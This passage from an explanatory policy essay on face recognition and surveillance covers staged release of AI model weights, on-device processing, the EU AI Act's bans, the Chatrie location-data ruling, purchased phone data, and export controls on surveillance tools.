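A developer can also open a model gradually. Shevlane, in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, studied two early attempts at this by OpenAI. OpenAI released GPT-2 in steadily more capable versions, and offered its successor, GPT-3, only through a hosted service. The staged release depended on cooperation from other researchers, and the Brown students published their copy before OpenAI had released its largest version. The hosted service let OpenAI keep control of who could use GPT-3.

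Under more recent proposals, the form of release would depend on how dangerous the model is. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) suggest letting only approved researchers download the riskiest models, much as UK Biobank shares medical data. Others could experiment with the models in a closed environment without getting the weights.

The November 2026 framework by Tse and colleagues, from the AI safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, is more detailed. It sorts models into three zones. Developers can publish the weights of green models. They must restrict or phase the release of yellow models, perhaps by limiting it to approved users or a hosted service, and suspend the release of red ones. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 gradually because of the risk of misuse. It first had selected security partners test the model, then widened hosted access, and published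 the weights last, after safety tests.

Under the framework, developers should judge the most dangerous version that somebody else could make from the weights, since further training can remove a model's safeguards. Some of the best current protections have failed after training on as few as ten unrelated examples. Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data gives longer-lasting protection, because the model never learns it. But this would do little to stop someone from adapting a camera model for face recognition, because a police force already has millions of labelled photographs and could train the model on those.

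The framework's red lines cover other dangers, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control over AI. State surveillance isn't among them, so a model that could search every camera in a city might be rated green. Even if developers added it to the red lines, vetting customers would be a poor defence against governments, because a national police force can prove its identity more easily than almost any other customer.

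### Keeping the data on the device

Processing pictures and sound on the device itself is a safeguard that doesn't depend on vetting, because no company then has a collection for the state to demand. Google has tried this with location data. It used to keep a record of where its users' phones had been, accurate to about 20 metres and updated every two minutes. According to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), police served thousands of warrants a year to find out whose phones had been near a crime. Google now leaves the record on the phone, so it would have no data to hand over under the same warrant.

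A doorbell could likewise recognise the owner's family on its own chip, send a short alert to the owner's phone and delete the picture. This requires a model small enough to run on a cheap chip, and narrow models suit that better than general ones.

The data is still exposed. Police can seize the device with a warrant, and a hacker who breaks in gets whatever it stores, including its analysis, as the leaking number plate readers showed. Alerts and backups may leave the device even if the video doesn't. A log that says "Chris at Front Door, 11:40 p.m." could be all that an investigator or a jealous husband needs. Chris can't prevent any of this, because the owner of the door controls the settings.

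The maker can also change what the device does, so an owner who relies on on-device processing has to trust every future update. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order requiring Apple to write software that would help unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple resisted, and the FBI dropped the case after a third party unlocked the phone. In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photographs against a list of known child abuse images before uploading them to Apple's storage service. Critics warned that a government could demand additions to the list, such as pictures popular with dissidents. Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022.

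None of this restrains a state that owns the cameras. Recognising faces on a police camera's own chip saves the police network and computing costs but gives people in the street no more privacy.

### What Europe bans

The EU's AI Act restricts some uses directly. Since February 2, 2025, it has banned AI systems that build or expand face recognition databases by collecting pictures indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras. Clearview built its database this way.

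The Act also bars police from identifying people in public places in real time by their faces or other physical features, with three exceptions. Police may do this to find missing people or victims of crimes such as trafficking, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to find suspects in certain serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A country must pass its own law to use these exceptions, and a judge or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police can start without approval but must apply for it within 24 hours.

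The ban leaves a large gap because it covers only live searches. If officers record a demonstration and search the faces a day later, the Act's weaker rules apply instead. The Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, even when a private company runs them. A security service could therefore do some of what the Act forbids the police to do, subject to national law and human rights law.

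Companies that break the bans risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The best evidence of how well such fines work comes from older data protection law. Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview, which has no office in the EU, said the law did not apply to it and is not known to have paid. France fined it another €5.2 million in 2023 for ignoring the regulator's order. Regulators have had more success with users inside their own countries. Sweden's data protection authority fined the national police about €250,000 in 2021 for using Clearview without permission.

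A government can also openly test the Act's limits. In March 2025 Hungary banned Pride marches and allowed the police to use face recognition to identify attendees. Attending a banned march is much less serious than the crimes in the Act's exceptions. But Hungarian police normally send pictures to a central institute for matching, so lawyers could dispute whether this counted as live recognition. The European Commission said it would examine the law. A huge crowd still marched in Budapest that June, and the police later said they would not penalise the participants, so there were no fines to challenge in court.

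### Warrants and purchased data in the United States

In the United States, protection depends mainly on whether a court treats something as a search under the Fourth Amendment. The Supreme Court extended that protection on June 29, 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*. After a robbery at a Virginia credit union in 2019, police used a warrant to ask Google which phones had been within 150 metres of it. Google first gave them limited data about many users, then more data about fewer, and finally three names, including Okello Chatrie, who was charged with the robbery.

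The Court ruled by six votes to three that the police had conducted a search when they obtained about two hours of Chatrie's location data. The government argued that two hours was too short to matter and that Chatrie had chosen to share his location with Google. Justice Kagan, writing for the majority, rejected both arguments because even two hours of data can reveal something deeply private, and people who carry smartphones to use the apps do not give up their constitutional rights by accepting the terms. The ruling goes further than *Jones*, where the concern was long-term monitoring. It also means protection for these records does not depend on a test like Bankston and Soltani's, which measures how much cheaper surveillance has become.

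The ruling may have little effect on Chatrie himself. According to NC Criminal Law, the evidence will probably stand because the police relied on a warrant in good faith, and courts generally admit such evidence even if the warrant later proves defective. The justices left a lower court to decide whether this warrant was valid. Justice Jackson would have ruled it invalid because no judge supervised Google and the police as they narrowed the search. The case also does not settle what police may do with number plate readers or video from public streets, since it concerned private records that a company held.

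The opinion refers to police who "demand" location records, so an agency can still argue that buying them is different. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it did not think the Court's 2018 ruling on phone records required a warrant for data that anyone could buy. In 2023 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that three of the department's agencies broke privacy rules when they used purchased phone location data. One employee reportedly used the data to track colleagues.

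Lawmakers have tried to close this gap. The House of Representatives passed a bill in April 2024 that would have required a court order for such purchases, but the Senate never voted on it. Montana restricted purchases by its own state and local agencies in 2025. In December 2024 the Federal Trade Commission acted against Gravy Analytics, whose subsidiary Venntel had sold location data to federal agencies. The commission's order barred the companies from selling data about visits to sensitive places such as clinics and churches, but it made an exception for some national security and law enforcement uses, which could let some of the government customers that had made the trade controversial keep buying the data.

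Private companies have faced much tougher enforcement. Illinois lets people sue over the misuse of their faceprints, and Facebook paid $650 million to settle one such case. Meta agreed in 2024 to pay Texas $1.4 billion over similar claims. Those sums help explain why Ring doesn't offer face recognition in either state. But the Illinois law exempts state and local government agencies, so it doesn't stop the police from making faceprints.

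### Export controls

Export law is meant to keep surveillance tools away from abusive governments abroad. The EU rewrote its rules in 2021, after years of debate that began when governments used European spyware during the Arab Spring. Wernick explains that the special controls cover items designed for covert surveillance through information and telecommunication systems, and depend on the risk of human rights violations in the destination country. Phone spyware clearly fits this definition, but a visible street camera with face recognition fits it less well, even though it may help a government find its critics just as much.

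Prosecutors have enforced European controls at least occasionally. In 2023, prosecutors in Munich charged four former managers of FinFisher, a German spyware maker that was by then insolvent, with selling its product to Turkey's intelligence service without a licence.

The United States has targeted particular buyers. In October 2019 it put 28 Chinese organisations on its trade blacklist over abuses in Xinjiang, including local police bureaus, the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua, and the face recognition companies SenseTime and Megvii. American firms need a licence to supply them. Hikvision's revenue still rose from about 58 billion yuan in 2019 to 81 billion in 2021. Revenue might have grown faster without the restrictions, but they did not stop the company from selling cameras.

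American export rules generally do not apply to software that its developer has published for anyone to download. A blacklisted camera maker can therefore download an open American vision model without a licence, though it needs one to buy an advanced American chip.
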